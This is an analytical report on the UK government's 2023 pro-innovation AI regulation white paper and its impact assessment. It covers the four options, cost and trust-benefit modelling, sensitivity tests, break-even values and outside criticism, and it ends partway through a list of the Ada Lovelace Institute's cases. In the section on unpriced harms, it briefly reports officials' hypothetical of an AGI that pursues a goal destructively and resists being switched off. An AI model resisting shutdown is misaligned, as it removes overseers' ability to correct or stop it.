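# The UK's 2023 AI regulation white paper and its impact assessment

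## What the white paper proposed and how its effects were to be appraised

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) is a white paper, a formal statement of policy that a UK government puts to Parliament, often before it drafts a law. Michelle Donelan, then the department's Secretary of State, presented it on 29 March 2023 and asked for comments. Alongside it, the department published the *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023). An impact assessment is the government's formal estimate of a proposed measure's costs and benefits compared with doing nothing. In this assessment, officials compared four ways of regulating AI and recommended one.

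No UK law at the time dealt specifically with AI, but various general laws applied to it. Officials counted at least 18 relevant legal frameworks containing more than 50 Acts, in areas such as data protection, equality, consumer rights and product safety. Companies told the government they struggled to work out which rules applied to them, and that regulators with overlapping remits made conflicting demands.

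Donelan's department set three aims for a new framework. The first was growth, through easier "responsible innovation" and less uncertainty about the rules. The second was public trust in AI. The third was for the UK to lead, both as a home for AI companies and in international talks about regulation. The department included protection from harm in the second aim, reasoning that if the government addressed risks, people would trust AI and use more of it. The only benefit that officials later gave a monetary value rests on the same reasoning.

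### Principles first, law perhaps later

The white paper describes AI by two traits that make it hard to regulate, rather than giving a legal definition. AI systems are adaptive, in that they learn patterns that people often cannot see in the data, so their logic is hard to explain. They are also autonomous, in that some make decisions without a human's express intent or ongoing control, so responsibility is hard to assign. Any system with both traits falls in scope, including large language models.

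The department proposed to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. It argued that labelling all AI in critical infrastructure "high risk" would make no sense, because some uses there, such as spotting superficial scratches on machinery, pose little risk. It also said that a chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop needs different treatment from a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis.

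Five principles were to guide regulators across all sectors:

- Safety, security and robustness. Systems should work reliably and securely throughout their life, and the people responsible should keep identifying and managing the risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability. People should be able to find out when and why an organisation uses AI and, to a degree that fits the risk, how the system reaches its decisions.
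- Fairness. Systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance. Someone identifiable should answer for the supply and use of each system.
- Contestability and redress. People should be able to challenge a harmful decision or outcome, though the department added that its initial approach would create no new rights and no new routes to redress.

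Existing regulators would apply these principles, each within its own remit: the Information Commissioner's Office for personal data, the Financial Conduct Authority for finance, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency for medical devices, and dozens more. The department argued that these bodies already knew their sectors, and that a new cross-sector AI regulator would cause confusion and come into conflict with them.

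The white paper proposed no new law at first. The department argued that rigid requirements could hold back innovation and would be slow to change as the technology moved. It cited a review in which Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, warned against rushing. Industry strongly agreed, but some regulators worried that they lacked any statutory basis for taking the principles into account. In response, the department said it expected, "when parliamentary time allows", to give regulators a legal duty to have due regard to the principles. It would not introduce the duty if monitoring showed that the voluntary version worked.

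A duty to have "due regard" to the principles is fairly weak. A regulator must be able to show that it has considered each principle, but it may then decide that its sector needs no action. The impact assessment gives the example of an AI supplier that behaves in a way that seems unfair but breaks no existing law. The regulator cannot punish the supplier, because the duty adds no powers. It can give priority to cases where a firm has both broken a law and departed from the principle, and it can tell central government that the regulator's powers fall short. Government might then legislate to close the gap. Officials conceded that this leaves a lag between a new risk and a law to deal with it, and that the approach "may not fully address all the risks associated with AI", but they judged the lag acceptable.

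A good deal therefore rested on the centre noticing things. The department proposed a set of central functions, which government itself would run at first:

- monitoring and evaluating whether the framework works
- helping regulators to apply the principles consistently
- keeping a risk register for the whole economy
- horizon scanning, that is, watching for new developments in AI
- supporting innovators, including through a sandbox
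- educating businesses and the public
- keeping the UK's rules compatible with those of other countries

A sandbox is a scheme in which regulators help companies bring a new product to market, sometimes by letting them test it under relaxed rules. The Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox had worked with more than 800 businesses and, according to the department, sped up their route to market by about 40% on average. The department planned to pilot an AI sandbox in one sector with several regulators, and preferred to start by offering tailored advice rather than a test environment.

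### Foundation models and remote risks

Foundation models are large AI models that developers train on broad data and that others can adapt to many uses. They fit badly into a scheme that regulates by use and by sector, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology recognised this. It wrote that large language models were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit, and that a defect in one model could quickly spread to every product built on it. Only a few organisations made such models, but many more deployed them.

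The white paper nonetheless called specific regulatory action "premature", for fear of stifling innovation and slowing adoption. It also declined to shift legal liability towards developers. It said that giving them too much responsibility for what third parties do with their models would hamper innovation. Instead, the central functions would monitor the field. The one concrete idea for stronger action was that government could track the computing power used to train a model, which is easier to measure than data or talent, and could perhaps require developers by law to report models over a certain size. The department asked about this idea in the consultation but did not propose it.

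The white paper discusses remote but severe risks in a few lines of a box about the central risk function, which would let government monitor "high impact but low probability" risks. The department gave two examples, existential risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI) and AI biosecurity risks. AGI means AI able to solve problems in any field that requires human-level intelligence. The box also says that a pro-innovation approach means tolerating some risk. Officials went a little further in the impact assessment, where they listed AGI among the market failures that justify government action. People who never use such a system could still be harmed by it, so its developers have too little reason to take that harm into account. Officials called it "prudent and sensible" to build up the capacity to regulate these risks, but none of the options they compared includes a measure aimed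 specifically at AGI.

### The four options

The options run from no change at all to a near copy of the European Union's plans.

| | Do-nothing option | Voluntary-principles option | Regulator-duty option (preferred) | Central-regulator option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New law | None | None | Yes, to put a duty on regulators | Yes, to create a regulator and bind businesses |
| Existing regulators | No change | Consider the principles voluntarily | Must have due regard to the principles | A new regulator enforces the new law |
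| Businesses | No change | Voluntary requirements | No new legal duties, though regulators may ask more of them under existing powers | Mandatory requirements that depend on risk |
| New fines | None | None | None | Up to £26.4 million or 6% of global revenue |
| New central machinery | None | None | Central functions | An AI regulator |

The central-regulator option copies the EU's AI Act as the European Commission drafted it in April 2021. That draft sorts AI systems by risk and bans a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. High-risk systems, such as software that scores exams, must pass an assessment before they go on the market and meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and security. Systems that deal directly with people must meet transparency requirements, and a voluntary code covers all other systems. The largest fines are for breaching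 the bans or the high-risk rules. Fines are capped at 4% of global revenue for other breaches and 2% for giving incorrect information.

Officials had also dropped the idea of minimum requirements for every AI system, which they thought would burden business without focusing on the worst risks. They decided against a single quality rating because they thought it would be meaningless across such different uses.

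The regulator-duty and central-regulator options are far apart, and nobody appraised a narrow law between them, such as one that bound only the handful of companies developing foundation models. The central-regulator option is not a proxy for such a law, because the 2021 draft predates ChatGPT and officials themselves said it was not set up for systems like that.

A second complication is that officials assumed all the options would start in 2023, to make them comparable. The government actually planned to launch without the statutory duty and before the central functions, which would take time to set up, were in their final form. At launch, the preferred policy would therefore have looked a lot like the voluntary-principles option. The figures for the regulator-duty option describe a later regime, which the government had reserved the right not to complete.

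### How the appraisal works

An impact assessment counts only what each option would change relative to a baseline, the world in which the government does nothing. The baseline scores zero by definition, though it can still include harms. In this assessment, the baseline is a UK in which AI use keeps growing under existing law, the EU brings in its Act as drafted in 2021, and UK firms that sell AI into the EU comply with that Act anyway.

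They add up the effects over ten years, in 2019 prices so that inflation drops out, and then discount them. Discounting reflects the ordinary preference for having money sooner and paying it later. At the Treasury's rate of 3.5% a year, an amount due in *n* years has a present value of the amount divided by 1.035 to the power *n*. An invented example:

At a discount rate of 3.5% a year, a £100 bill due in ten years counts as £100 ÷ 1.035¹⁰, or about £71. A £100 bill every year for ten years, starting now, counts as about £861, compared with £1,000 undiscounted.

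Officials monetised effects, giving them a value in pounds, where they could, and rated the rest low, medium or high. A reader can compare the ratings for a single effect across the options, but two different effects rated "high" may not be similar in size.

The headline result is the net present social value, which is the present value of all monetised benefits minus that of all monetised costs. Rated effects are left out, so even a benefit rated "high" adds nothing to the total. A negative total, which all three active options have, therefore does not settle whether a policy is worth having. The size of the shortfall is the break-even value, the amount that the uncounted benefits would have to be worth for the total to reach zero.

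UK practice also distinguishes direct costs to business, which are immediate and unavoidable, from indirect costs, which arise as later effects. Officials subtract any direct benefits from the direct costs and spread the result evenly over the period to get a yearly figure, which is £29.7 million for the regulator-duty option.

Departments may assess a measure twice, first at the consultation stage, while proposals are still open, and again at the final stage, to support the settled policy. The AI assessment was a consultation-stage one. The consultation covered both the white paper and the assessment and closed on 21 June 2023, according to the official publication page, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI regulation* (2023). Officials wrote that some of their assumptions "do not have sufficient supporting evidence" and that they had included the calculations to show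 how they proposed to estimate the effects. They concluded that the impacts "can not be accurately estimated at this stage" because AI systems vary too much and change too fast, there was no precedent to learn from, and the preferred option left the real decisions to regulators, who had not yet made them.

### Who checks the sums

The Regulatory Policy Committee independently advises the government on the quality of impact assessments. It can rate an assessment green if it is fit for purpose, or red if it is not. The committee stresses that a red rating means the evidence for a policy is lacking, not that the policy is flawed. At the consultation stage, it looks mainly at whether the department has considered a sensible range of options, including ones without regulation. At the final stage, it examines more closely whether the department has quantified everything it could.

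*Better Regulation Framework* (2020), published by the then business department, BEIS, set out the rules in force in March 2023. They required the Committee to scrutinise a final-stage assessment if the net direct cost or saving to business exceeded £5 million a year. The figure for the regulator-duty option was nearly six times that, but scrutiny was optional at consultation stage, whatever the cost.

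The cover sheet of the AI assessment carries a Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) reference, RPC-DCMS-5260(1), but the space after "RPC Opinion" is blank. (DCMS was the culture and digital department, which ran AI policy until early 2023.) The publication page offers the white paper and the assessment but no opinion, although BEIS told departments to publish any opinion next to the consultation document. The AI assessment is also missing from the Committee's *2023 DCMS RPC Opinions*, which does list a data protection bill. In its formal opinion on that bill, *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill* (2023), the Committee rated a final-stage assessment fit for purpose nineteen days before the white paper came out.

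The Committee most likely issued no formal opinion on the AI assessment. It may have given informal advice, which it neither rates nor publishes. The reference number suggests that the Committee and the department had at least been in touch.

The Regulatory Policy Committee (2020) had already complained that compulsory scrutiny often came only after ministers had made up their minds, and asked for it at consultation stage as well. It repeated the request in *The case for independent scrutiny of impact assessments* (2021), arguing that people who answer a consultation are better informed when someone independent has already challenged and corrected the figures. The government later reformed the framework, but the Committee dates the new version to September 2023, about three months after the AI consultation closed.

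## The modelled costs of each option

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology put the ten-year cost of the voluntary-principles option at £203.4 million, the regulator-duty option at £387.0 million and the central-regulator option at £7,566.7 million. Compliance, the work businesses do to bring their AI systems into line, is the biggest cost in each case, making up just over half the total for the first two options and 88% for the central regulator.

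| Present value over ten years, £ million | Voluntary-principles option | Regulator-duty option | Central-regulator option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up new bodies | 0 | 2.9 | 17.5 |
| Running the regulation | 45.0 | 128.6 | 367.9 |
| Familiarisation (reading the rules) | 2.7 | 5.2 | 33.7 |
| Compliance | 107.4 | 201.9 | 6,664.0 |
| Lost profit from prohibited systems | 48.4 | 48.4 | 483.7 |
| Total (rounded separately) | 203.4 | 387.0 | 7,566.7 |

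Officials rated some other costs without putting a monetary value on them, such as higher prices for consumers and the accidental banning of harmless systems. They also assumed that every firm would obey the rules, so the totals include no fines.

### Regulators, reading time and bans

Officials estimated the cost of running the regulation by multiplying headcount by £106,000 per employee, then adding 10% because such estimates tend to be optimistic. A central regulator with 300 staff would cost £34.9 million in 2023. The regulator-duty option would need 50 people for the central functions, plus extra staff at 61 existing regulators. Officials assumed that each of those regulators has 300 employees and would grow by 0.3%, which comes to 55 extra people in total.

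The official model's 55 staff are very few for a policy that leaves most of the decisions to the 61 regulators. *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), a separate model that the government commissioned from the consultancy Frontier Economics, assumed 458 extra staff at the same regulators. Its version of sectoral regulation includes mandatory rules, so the regulators would have more to do. Still, using 458 instead of 55 in the official model would raise the ten-year running cost from £129 million to about £620 million, more than the whole modelled cost of the regulator-duty option.

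Familiarisation is cheap by comparison. Officials assumed that one person in a small firm, ten in a medium one and twenty in a large one would each spend three hours reading a 60-page document, at £36.45 an hour. The EU's draft is longer, so reading it would cost £197 per person instead of £109. These figures are minimums because officials had too little evidence to include training or legal advice.

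Officials estimated that 3.25% of AI firms, or 110 firms in 2023, sell something that the EU draft would ban. At an average revenue of £3.4 million and a profit margin of 10%, those firms would lose about £37 million in profit that year. The two lighter options contain no new bans, but officials expected regulators to force some products off the market under existing law, and assumed that this would cost a tenth as much.

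### Compliance in 2023, step by step

The model covers 3,388 AI firms, which develop and sell AI, and about 573,000 adopting firms, which use AI in some other line of business. Officials assumed that 8.1% of systems are high-risk and cost £36,981 each to bring into line with EU-style rules. Another 39.0% interact with people and cost £3,305 each. The rest cost nothing. Averaged over all systems, that gives:

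(8.1% × £36,981) + (39.0% × £3,305) = about £4,284 per system per year

For the lighter options, officials took 10% of that, or £428. They then multiplied the cost by the number of systems per firm, the number of firms and the share of firms that take any action. They halved the usual cost for adopting firms, reasoning that AI matters less to their business. The table's figures for systems per firm are averages implied by the published totals.

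| | Cost per system | Systems per firm | Firms | Share that acts | Reduction for adopters | Cost in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator duty, AI firms | £428 | 3.36 | 3,388 | 80% | none | £3.9 million |
| Regulator duty, adopting firms | £428 | 1.04 | 573,059 | 10% | 50% | £12.8 million |
| Central regulator, AI firms | £4,284 | 3.36 | 3,388 | 100% | none | £48.8 million |
| Central regulator, adopting firms | £4,284 | 1.04 | 573,059 | 40% | 50% | £512.8 million |

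The regulator-duty option therefore costs businesses £16.7 million in 2023, and the central-regulator option costs them £561.6 million, about 34 times as much. Adopting firms pay 40 times as much in total under the central-regulator option, because four times as many of them act and each one that acts pays ten times as much. The increase is smaller for AI firms, at 12.5 times, because most of them act under either option.

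The options differ in only two inputs, the cost per firm and the share of firms that act. Officials graded their confidence in each assumption green, amber or red. They graded both of these red, along with the 50% reduction for adopting firms, and the source entry for all three reads "No evidence to support this estimate". It is reasonable to expect a regime with no new duties on business to cost less than one with many, but nothing in the assessment supports a tenfold difference rather than, say, a threefold one.

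### Most of the bill falls on firms that do not sell AI

Firms that adopt AI account for 91% of compliance costs under the central regulator option. Officials assumed that 40% of these firms, or roughly 229,000, would have to comply, because a government survey had found that about 40% of businesses using AI developed it in-house.

Frontier Economics had warned about this figure because some businesses that told the survey they developed AI may have had in mind software that would not legally count as AI. The consultancy therefore estimated in-house costs in two ways. The first scaled up from AI firms' costs, assuming that 40% of AI development is in-house, which puts in-house developers' costs at about two-thirds of AI firms' costs. The second multiplied the number of in-house developers in the survey by the cost per system and gave a far higher figure.

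Officials used a version of the higher method. Under the lower one, adopting firms would pay about £33 million in 2023 instead of £513 million, and total compliance costs under a central regulator would fall from £562 million to about £81 million. If applied to both options, the lower method would also cut the gap between them from 34-fold to 12.5-fold. Neither document gives enough information to tell which method is more accurate, but the choice affects the headline cost of the central regulator more than anything officials tested.

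### Where the cost per system came from

The figure of £36,981 goes back to a 2021 study that the think tank CEPS carried out for the European Commission. Frontier Economics set out in its annexes how it adapted that study. For each high-risk system, the Commission's study allowed about 707 hours of work, including a fifth of a full-time post, and €5,500 of other spending. This paid for checking training data, keeping records, testing, human oversight and informing users. Frontier Economics halved the sum because IT firms had already prepared for similar rules, such as the EU's data protection law. It then added the pre-market check, called a conformity assessment, at 150 hours and €18,200 in fees. With the higher hourly wage that officials used, the calculation is:

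½ × (707 hours × £36.45 + £4,890) + (150 hours × £36.45 + £16,182) = about £36,980

Officials graded this figure green, but it is probably too high. The model applies the full cost every year, including the conformity assessment, which makes up 59% of it. A firm that left its system unchanged would not normally need a new assessment each year.

The £3,305 for other systems that interact with people also looks high. The duty is mainly to tell people they are dealing with AI. The Commission's study did not estimate its cost, so Frontier Economics used 80% of the cost of the much heavier duty to inform users of high-risk systems. The resulting figure equals about 91 hours of skilled work per system per year and contributes 30% of the average cost of £4,284.

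Other choices may have made the estimate too low. The halving was meant for IT firms that had already prepared, but officials applied it to firms that used AI in every industry, then halved those firms' costs again.

The estimated share of high-risk systems also has a weak basis. The Commission's study assumed 10% and, according to Frontier Economics, did not explain why. Frontier's own figure rests on the judgement of government officials, who sorted industries into low, medium and high risk and decided that 0%, 20% and 40% of the AI firms in them, respectively, would count as high-risk. More than half of all AI firms were in information and communication, which officials had rated low risk, so the average was 8.1%. Officials then applied that average to firms that adopt AI, though these are spread quite differently across industries.

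### What the sensitivity tests vary

Officials ran three kinds of sensitivity test to see how much the modelled costs changed under different assumptions. They changed the share of firms that act, doubled the number of systems per firm, and raised the high-risk share to 33%. The 33% figure came from a 2022 survey in which a third of the European start-ups that responded thought the EU draft might class them as high-risk.

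| Ten-year compliance cost, £ million | Regulator-duty option | Central-regulator option | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 201.9 | 6,664.0 | 33 |
| Fewer firms act | 113.8 | 3,524.5 | 31 |
| More firms act | 365.3 | 9,675.1 | 26 |
| Twice as many systems per firm | 403.8 | 13,327.9 | 33 |
| 33% of systems are high-risk | 636.7 | 21,015.0 | 33 |

Officials concluded that the tests strengthened the case against a central regulator, because its costs could rise by billions of pounds while those of the regulator-duty option could rise only by hundreds of millions. But the model calculates the cost of the regulator-duty option as a fraction of the cost of a central regulator, so doubling the number of systems or raising the high-risk share multiplies both costs by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. The tests show how uncertain the absolute cost of EU-style rules is,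 but they provide almost no evidence of how much cheaper the regulator-duty option would be.

Officials did not vary the assumption that firms would spend 10% of the EU-style amount. The cost rises in proportion to this percentage, so the regulator-duty option would cost firms £101 million over ten years at 5%, £606 million at 30% and about £2.0 billion at 100%. Even the highest figure is less than a third of the £6.7 billion for a central regulator, because the model has far fewer adopting firms taking action under the regulator-duty option.

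In the tests, the share of firms that act also rises or falls for both options together. Combining the high estimate for the regulator duty with the low estimate for the central regulator lowers the ratio to about 10. The ranking of the two options is therefore fairly robust, but the size of the gap depends on which estimates are used.

### The Frontier Economics study

Frontier Economics compared two hypothetical regimes against a baseline of no new regulation. In one, a central regulator would enforce rules like those in the EU's draft AI Act. In the other, existing sector regulators would ban some systems and impose requirements on high-risk ones, and every remaining AI firm would have to meet minimum transparency standards and assess itself. This second regime was much stricter than the government's regulator-duty option, although both relied on existing regulators.

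The consultancy measured lost revenue in the AI sector rather than adding up costs. In its model, banned firms lose all their revenue. Other firms pass half their compliance costs on to customers, who then buy less. A firm leaves the market if the remaining half exceeds its profit, and firms that stay cut their research spending. Uncertainty about the new rules also reduces venture capital for two years. Greater consumer trust offsets part of the loss.

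On this basis, Frontier Economics estimated that the UK would lose £3 billion more in AI revenue between 2023 and 2032 under a central regulator than under sectoral regulation, or around 2% of the revenue it projected for the sector. The gap of about £7 billion in the impact assessment counts costs and lost profit, so the two figures are not comparable. Both documents use a 10% profit margin, which makes £3 billion of revenue worth about £300 million in profit.

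The result depends mostly on bans. Frontier Economics assumed that sector regulators, knowing their industries better, would ban half as many firms as a central regulator and class half as many as high-risk. It based that view on conversations with experts and companies, and agreed the figure with government officials. It interviewed seven AI companies, held a workshop with seven more, and spoke to one regulator and two AI experts. Frontier acknowledges in its report that the difference in revenue lost to bans is "assumption-driven".

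In the study, however, AI firms would pay slightly more in total compliance costs under sectoral regulation, because the minimum standards apply to all of them. For a small or medium-sized firm, compliance for a high-risk system would cost £29,759 under sectoral regulation and £33,906 under a central regulator, a saving of 12%. Officials assumed a saving of 90% for the regulator-duty option. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the government's option puts no new duties on firms. But the study suggests that much of the assumed saving would disappear if regulators later imposed requirements as demanding as those in the EU draft.

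### No estimate for a narrow law

Both models group firms by size and by the EU's risk categories, and both assume that a large AI firm had ten AI systems in 2020. This approach suits a market of many ordinary products, but not frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which only a handful of companies develop. Neither model therefore estimates the cost of a narrow law on frontier AI, which was not among the four options. According to the annexes, the main Frontier Economics report dates from May 2022, six months before ChatGPT was released.

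The central-regulator figure is a poor guide to what a law binding only a few developers would cost, because it comes mainly from multiplying a modest cost per firm by hundreds of thousands of firms. Ten developers would each have to spend roughly £80 million a year to reach the same ten-year compliance cost, or about £2.5 million a year to match the regulator-duty option.

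## The benefit estimate, the unpriced harms and the choice of option

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology put a value in pounds on only one benefit, the extra profit AI firms would make as people came to trust AI and buy more of it. Over ten years, this comes to £35.9 million for each of the two lighter options and £56.7 million for the central regulator. The estimated costs of all three options are higher than this benefit, so doing nothing, which has a net value of zero, comes out best on money alone.

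| Ten-year present value, £ million | Voluntary-principles option | Regulator-duty option | Central-regulator option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monetised costs | 203.4 | 387.0 | 7,566.7 |
| Monetised benefits | 35.9 | 35.9 | 56.7 |
| Net present social value | −167.6 | −351.1 | −7,510.1 |
| **Benefits rated but not counted** | | | |
| Clearer rules for business | Low | Medium | Medium |
| New markets, such as AI auditing | Low | Low | Low |
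| Reduced risks and harms | Low | Medium | High |
| More informed choice for consumers | Low | Low | High |
| Better and more trustworthy AI | Low | Low | High |

### From trust to profit

Officials measured trust on a five-point scale. Experts whom the government consulted estimated that either of the lighter options would raise average trust by 0.05 points. The literature on shopping lists five kinds of risk that put buyers off, and officials thought AI regulation would affect two of them, social risk and security risk, so they counted 40% of the change. They multiplied the result by 0.12, the estimated effect of perceived risk on people's intention to buy, and then by the AI sector's revenue and a 10% profit margin:

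0.05 × 40% × 0.12 × £11,232 million × 10% = £2.7 million in 2023

The experts expected the central regulator to raise trust by 0.08 points, which gives a benefit of £4.2 million. Officials also assumed that people who trust AI share more data and that this makes AI firms more productive, but this effect adds only about £0.1 million in 2023.

The 0.12 comes from *Effects of perceived service quality, website quality, and reputation on purchase intention* (2021), a study of online shopping. Officials called it a "weak assumption" and graded both it and the trust gains red. The 40% depends on weighting all five kinds of risk equally. The calculation also equates a 0.0024 rise in the intention to buy with a 0.24% rise in revenue, though people do not always buy what they intend to.

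There is better evidence that regulation increases trust to some degree. *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), a report from the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, says that 62% of people in a nationally representative survey said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI. This supports the claim that regulation increases trust, but it doesn't show by how much or whether spending would change.

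When officials varied the trust gain and the 0.12 together, the ten-year benefit of the lighter options ranged from £4.2 million to £121.6 million. Even the highest estimate is £265.4 million less than the cost of the regulator duty. The duty would need to raise trust by about 0.54 points to cover its cost, more than ten times what the experts expected. The method counts only AI firms' profits as a benefit, so it could not have justified the central regulator and its EU-style rules at their estimated cost, however well they worked. The benefit rises in proportion to trust, and even moving the whole public from the bottom of the scale to the top would be worth about £2.8 billion, well under half the option's cost.

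The experts expected the same trust gain from both lighter options because neither bans anything or puts new requirements on AI systems. The preferred option therefore brings no more monetised benefit than voluntary principles, although it costs £183.6 million more. This is hard to reconcile with the ratings, because officials argued that people trust AI more when regulation makes it safer, and they expected the regulator duty to reduce harm more than voluntary principles would.

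### What the totals leave out

Officials rated harm reduction low under voluntary principles, which regulators could ignore. They rated it medium under the duty on regulators, because regulators would be more likely to act and would have central support. They rated it high under a central regulator, which could enforce its rules. They did not put a monetary value on the reduction, explaining that the harms vary widely and that many, such as bias, are not financial.

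Officials did make one rough calculation, taken from Frontier Economics, of the benefit of reducing discrimination at work. The Centre for Economics and Business Research, a consultancy, had estimated in 2018 that workplace discrimination cost the UK economy £127 billion. If AI were responsible for 1% of that and regulation prevented a tenth of AI's share, the benefit would be £127 million, which officials rounded to "roughly £100m". They offered no evidence for either percentage and did not say which option would achieve the reduction. They also could not say what period the £100 million covered, because the original study was no longer online.

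Officials gave AGI even less attention. They described two ways it could lead to an existential catastrophe. Someone might program an AI system to do something devastating, or might give it a beneficial goal that it then pursues by destructive means, perhaps resisting attempts to switch it off. They also noted that AGI could greatly benefit future generations. They listed AGI among the reasons for government to act, but gave it no probability, value or rating of its own. Their table of benefits covers businesses and consumers but not third parties, even though they argued for acting on AGI because it could harm people who never use it.

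Officials planned to quantify some harms in the final-stage assessment. The research they described for this was an experiment on ranking and recommendation algorithms in online shopping.

### How the regulator duty won

Every option showed a net cost, so officials listed each one's pros and cons under the policy's three objectives: growth, public trust and global leadership.

On growth, the impact assessment listed clearer rules, small burdens, requirements suited to each context and better coordination between regulators as advantages of the regulator duty. It said a central regulator would also make the rules clearer, but would impose large burdens, be inflexible and reduce innovation. On leadership, it listed no advantages for a central regulator and said that this option would expose the UK to changes in EU law and create trade barriers with countries outside the EU.

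The central regulator did best on trust. Officials expected its bans and mandatory requirements to reduce AI risks "significantly" and to give consumers new rights. They acknowledged that the regulator duty offered no explicit new rights and no new powers to close gaps in the law, but concluded that it struck the best balance overall. They rejected doing nothing because it would leave the risks and the confusion in place and might lead the UK to adopt another country's framework by default.

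Officials did not weight the objectives or say how much harm reduction would justify a given burden. Preventing harm is only part of one of the three objectives, so an option could do very well at preventing harm and still be rejected. The comparison with voluntary principles is also closer than the conclusion suggests. The regulator duty costs £183.6 million more and raises two ratings from low to medium, harm reduction and clearer rules for business.

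### The argument from uncertainty

Officials also argued that uncertainty about costs was a reason to choose the regulator duty. Regulation might cost far more than estimated, so they preferred to start with small changes, monitor the results and legislate where a gap appeared. They expected the delay before any new law to be tolerable because the UK Parliament is fast by international standards.

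For many harms this is sensible. Suppose, as an invented example, that a type of hiring software discriminates against applicants at a cost of £50 million a year, and that government takes three years to notice and pass a law. The delay costs £150 million, which is a serious loss to the people affected but far less than the extra £7.2 billion that officials expected a central regulator to cost. Waiting also lets Parliament aim the law at the actual problem, and firms cannot recover money they spend complying with a badly designed law.

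The argument depends on harm growing slowly enough for people to notice it and change the law. It is much weaker if the harm is sudden or irreversible, as with a pandemic that someone starts with AI's help, because most of the damage is done before the evidence is available. Monitoring might still give some warning, and the preferred option included £5.8 million a year for central functions, but a warning only helps if somebody has the power to act on it in time.

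Officials also treated the risk of higher compliance costs as a reason to regulate lightly. Harms several times worse than expected would have been a reason to regulate more, but officials had put no monetary value on the harms and so ran no sensitivity test on them.

### What the missing benefits would have to be worth

The published totals are enough to calculate break-even values, although officials did not do so. Dividing each option's shortfall by 8.61, the discount factor for ten yearly payments, gives the uncounted benefit that the option would need each year to break even. This is about £19 million for voluntary principles, £41 million for the regulator duty and £872 million for the central regulator.

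The regulator duty's £41 million threshold is low, at about 60p a year for each UK resident. If the £100 million for discrimination is a yearly figure, that harm alone would exceed the threshold. If it covers all ten years, the option would still be about £250 million short.

Officials also left out a possible gain to business. They suggested that better regulation could lead UK firms to spend an extra £2 billion to £4 billion a year on AI by 2025. The benefit would be whatever the country gained from this spending beyond its costs. A net gain of 2% on £2 billion would be £40 million a year, almost exactly what the regulator duty needs.

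The central regulator faces a much higher bar. To be worth choosing over the regulator duty, it would need another £7.16 billion of uncounted benefits over ten years. One way to picture this is as insurance against a disaster. Cutting the chance of a loss by one percentage point is worth, on average, 1% of the loss. Dividing the extra cost by the size of the loss therefore gives the reduction in risk that would justify it:

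£7.16 billion ÷ £1 trillion = about 0.72 percentage points

The central regulator would be worth its extra cost if it lowered the chance of a £1 trillion loss by 0.72 percentage points, for example from 2% to 1.28%. The table gives the same calculation for other losses, all in present values.

| Size of the loss | Reduction in risk that justifies the regulator duty over doing nothing | Further reduction that justifies the central regulator over the regulator duty |
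|---|---|---|
| £100 billion | 0.35 percentage points | 7.2 percentage points |
| £1 trillion | 0.035 percentage points | 0.72 percentage points |
| £10 trillion | 0.0035 percentage points | 0.072 percentage points |

These thresholds are probably too high. They ignore every other benefit, and most people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe. They also rely on the official cost of a central regulator. If we use whichever of Frontier Economics' two methods for in-house developers gives the lower estimate, the cost gap between the options falls to roughly £1.6 billion, and the threshold for a £1 trillion loss falls to about 0.16 percentage points.

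The arithmetic shows that even a small reduction in a very large risk can be worth billions. However, nothing in the assessment shows that the April 2021 EU draft would have reduced the risk of a catastrophe by any of these amounts.

### Consultation responses and outside critics

In February 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its response to the consultation, with an annex summarising 64 written responses on the impact assessment. More than half of respondents disagreed that officials had covered current and future harms comprehensively. Many of the critics said the case for intervention omitted unexpected harms or existential and systemic risks. Asked for further evidence, almost half of those who wrote an answer said AI's impacts were much larger and more harmful than the assessment implied.

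The idea behind the trust model drew more support, with over half of respondents agreeing that trust is a significant driver of demand for AI. About a quarter disagreed, and those who explained why pointed to profit, technical progress and companies' fear of missing out. Just over a third agreed with officials' assessment of the options against the objectives, and about as many disagreed. The respondents were self-selected and the annex reports no alternative estimates of harm, so it is better evidence of where people saw gaps than of how large those gaps are.

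Carnegie UK (2023), a foundation whose proposals underpin the Online Safety Bill, called the white paper's "wait and see" approach "fundamentally flawed", arguing that harms would become entrenched long before regulators had gathered enough evidence to act. It wanted the government to follow a version of the precautionary principle published in 2002 by a group of government risk specialists. This version calls for precautions when there is good reason to expect harm but too much uncertainty to assess the risk with confidence. Officials had also described AI's impacts as too uncertain to assess with confidence, but they took this as a reason to learn from experience first.

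This kind of precaution can allow activity to go ahead while those responsible manage the risks, so it need not mean a ban. Carnegie UK cited the example of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires suppliers of equipment for use at work to test that it is safe. The government had confirmed in 2018 that this duty covers AI software. However, the principle provides no way to decide how much precaution is worth its cost. Carnegie UK's precedents include BSE (mad cow disease), but also the scares over genetically modified food and nanotechnology, and it accepted that the media had amplified risks both "real and imagined".

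Carnegie UK agreed with the government that a new AI regulator would cause confusion, but was concerned that existing regulators lacked the resources and powers to regulate AI. Ofcom, the communications regulator, had permission to recruit 300 people for online safety alone, while officials had modelled 55 extra staff across 61 regulators.

The Ada Lovelace Institute looked at what those regulators could actually do, which makes its work a useful check on the "medium" rating for harm reduction. It found that no single regulator had clear oversight of recruitment and employment, much of the public sector, or unregulated industries such as retail. It also commissioned the law firm AWO to examine three hypothetical cases, on the assumption that the white paper's proposals and a pending data protection bill both took effect:

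- An employer uses AI to manage shifts. AWO thought regulators were unlikely to prevent harm, because the two responsible bodies had limited information, powers and resources. Workers would find it impractical to enforce their rights.
- A lender analyses biometric data to assess a mortgage application. Protection was better here, since the Financial Conduct Authority has strong powers and customers can take complaints to a free ombudsman. Applicants would still struggle to discover that the system had harmed them.
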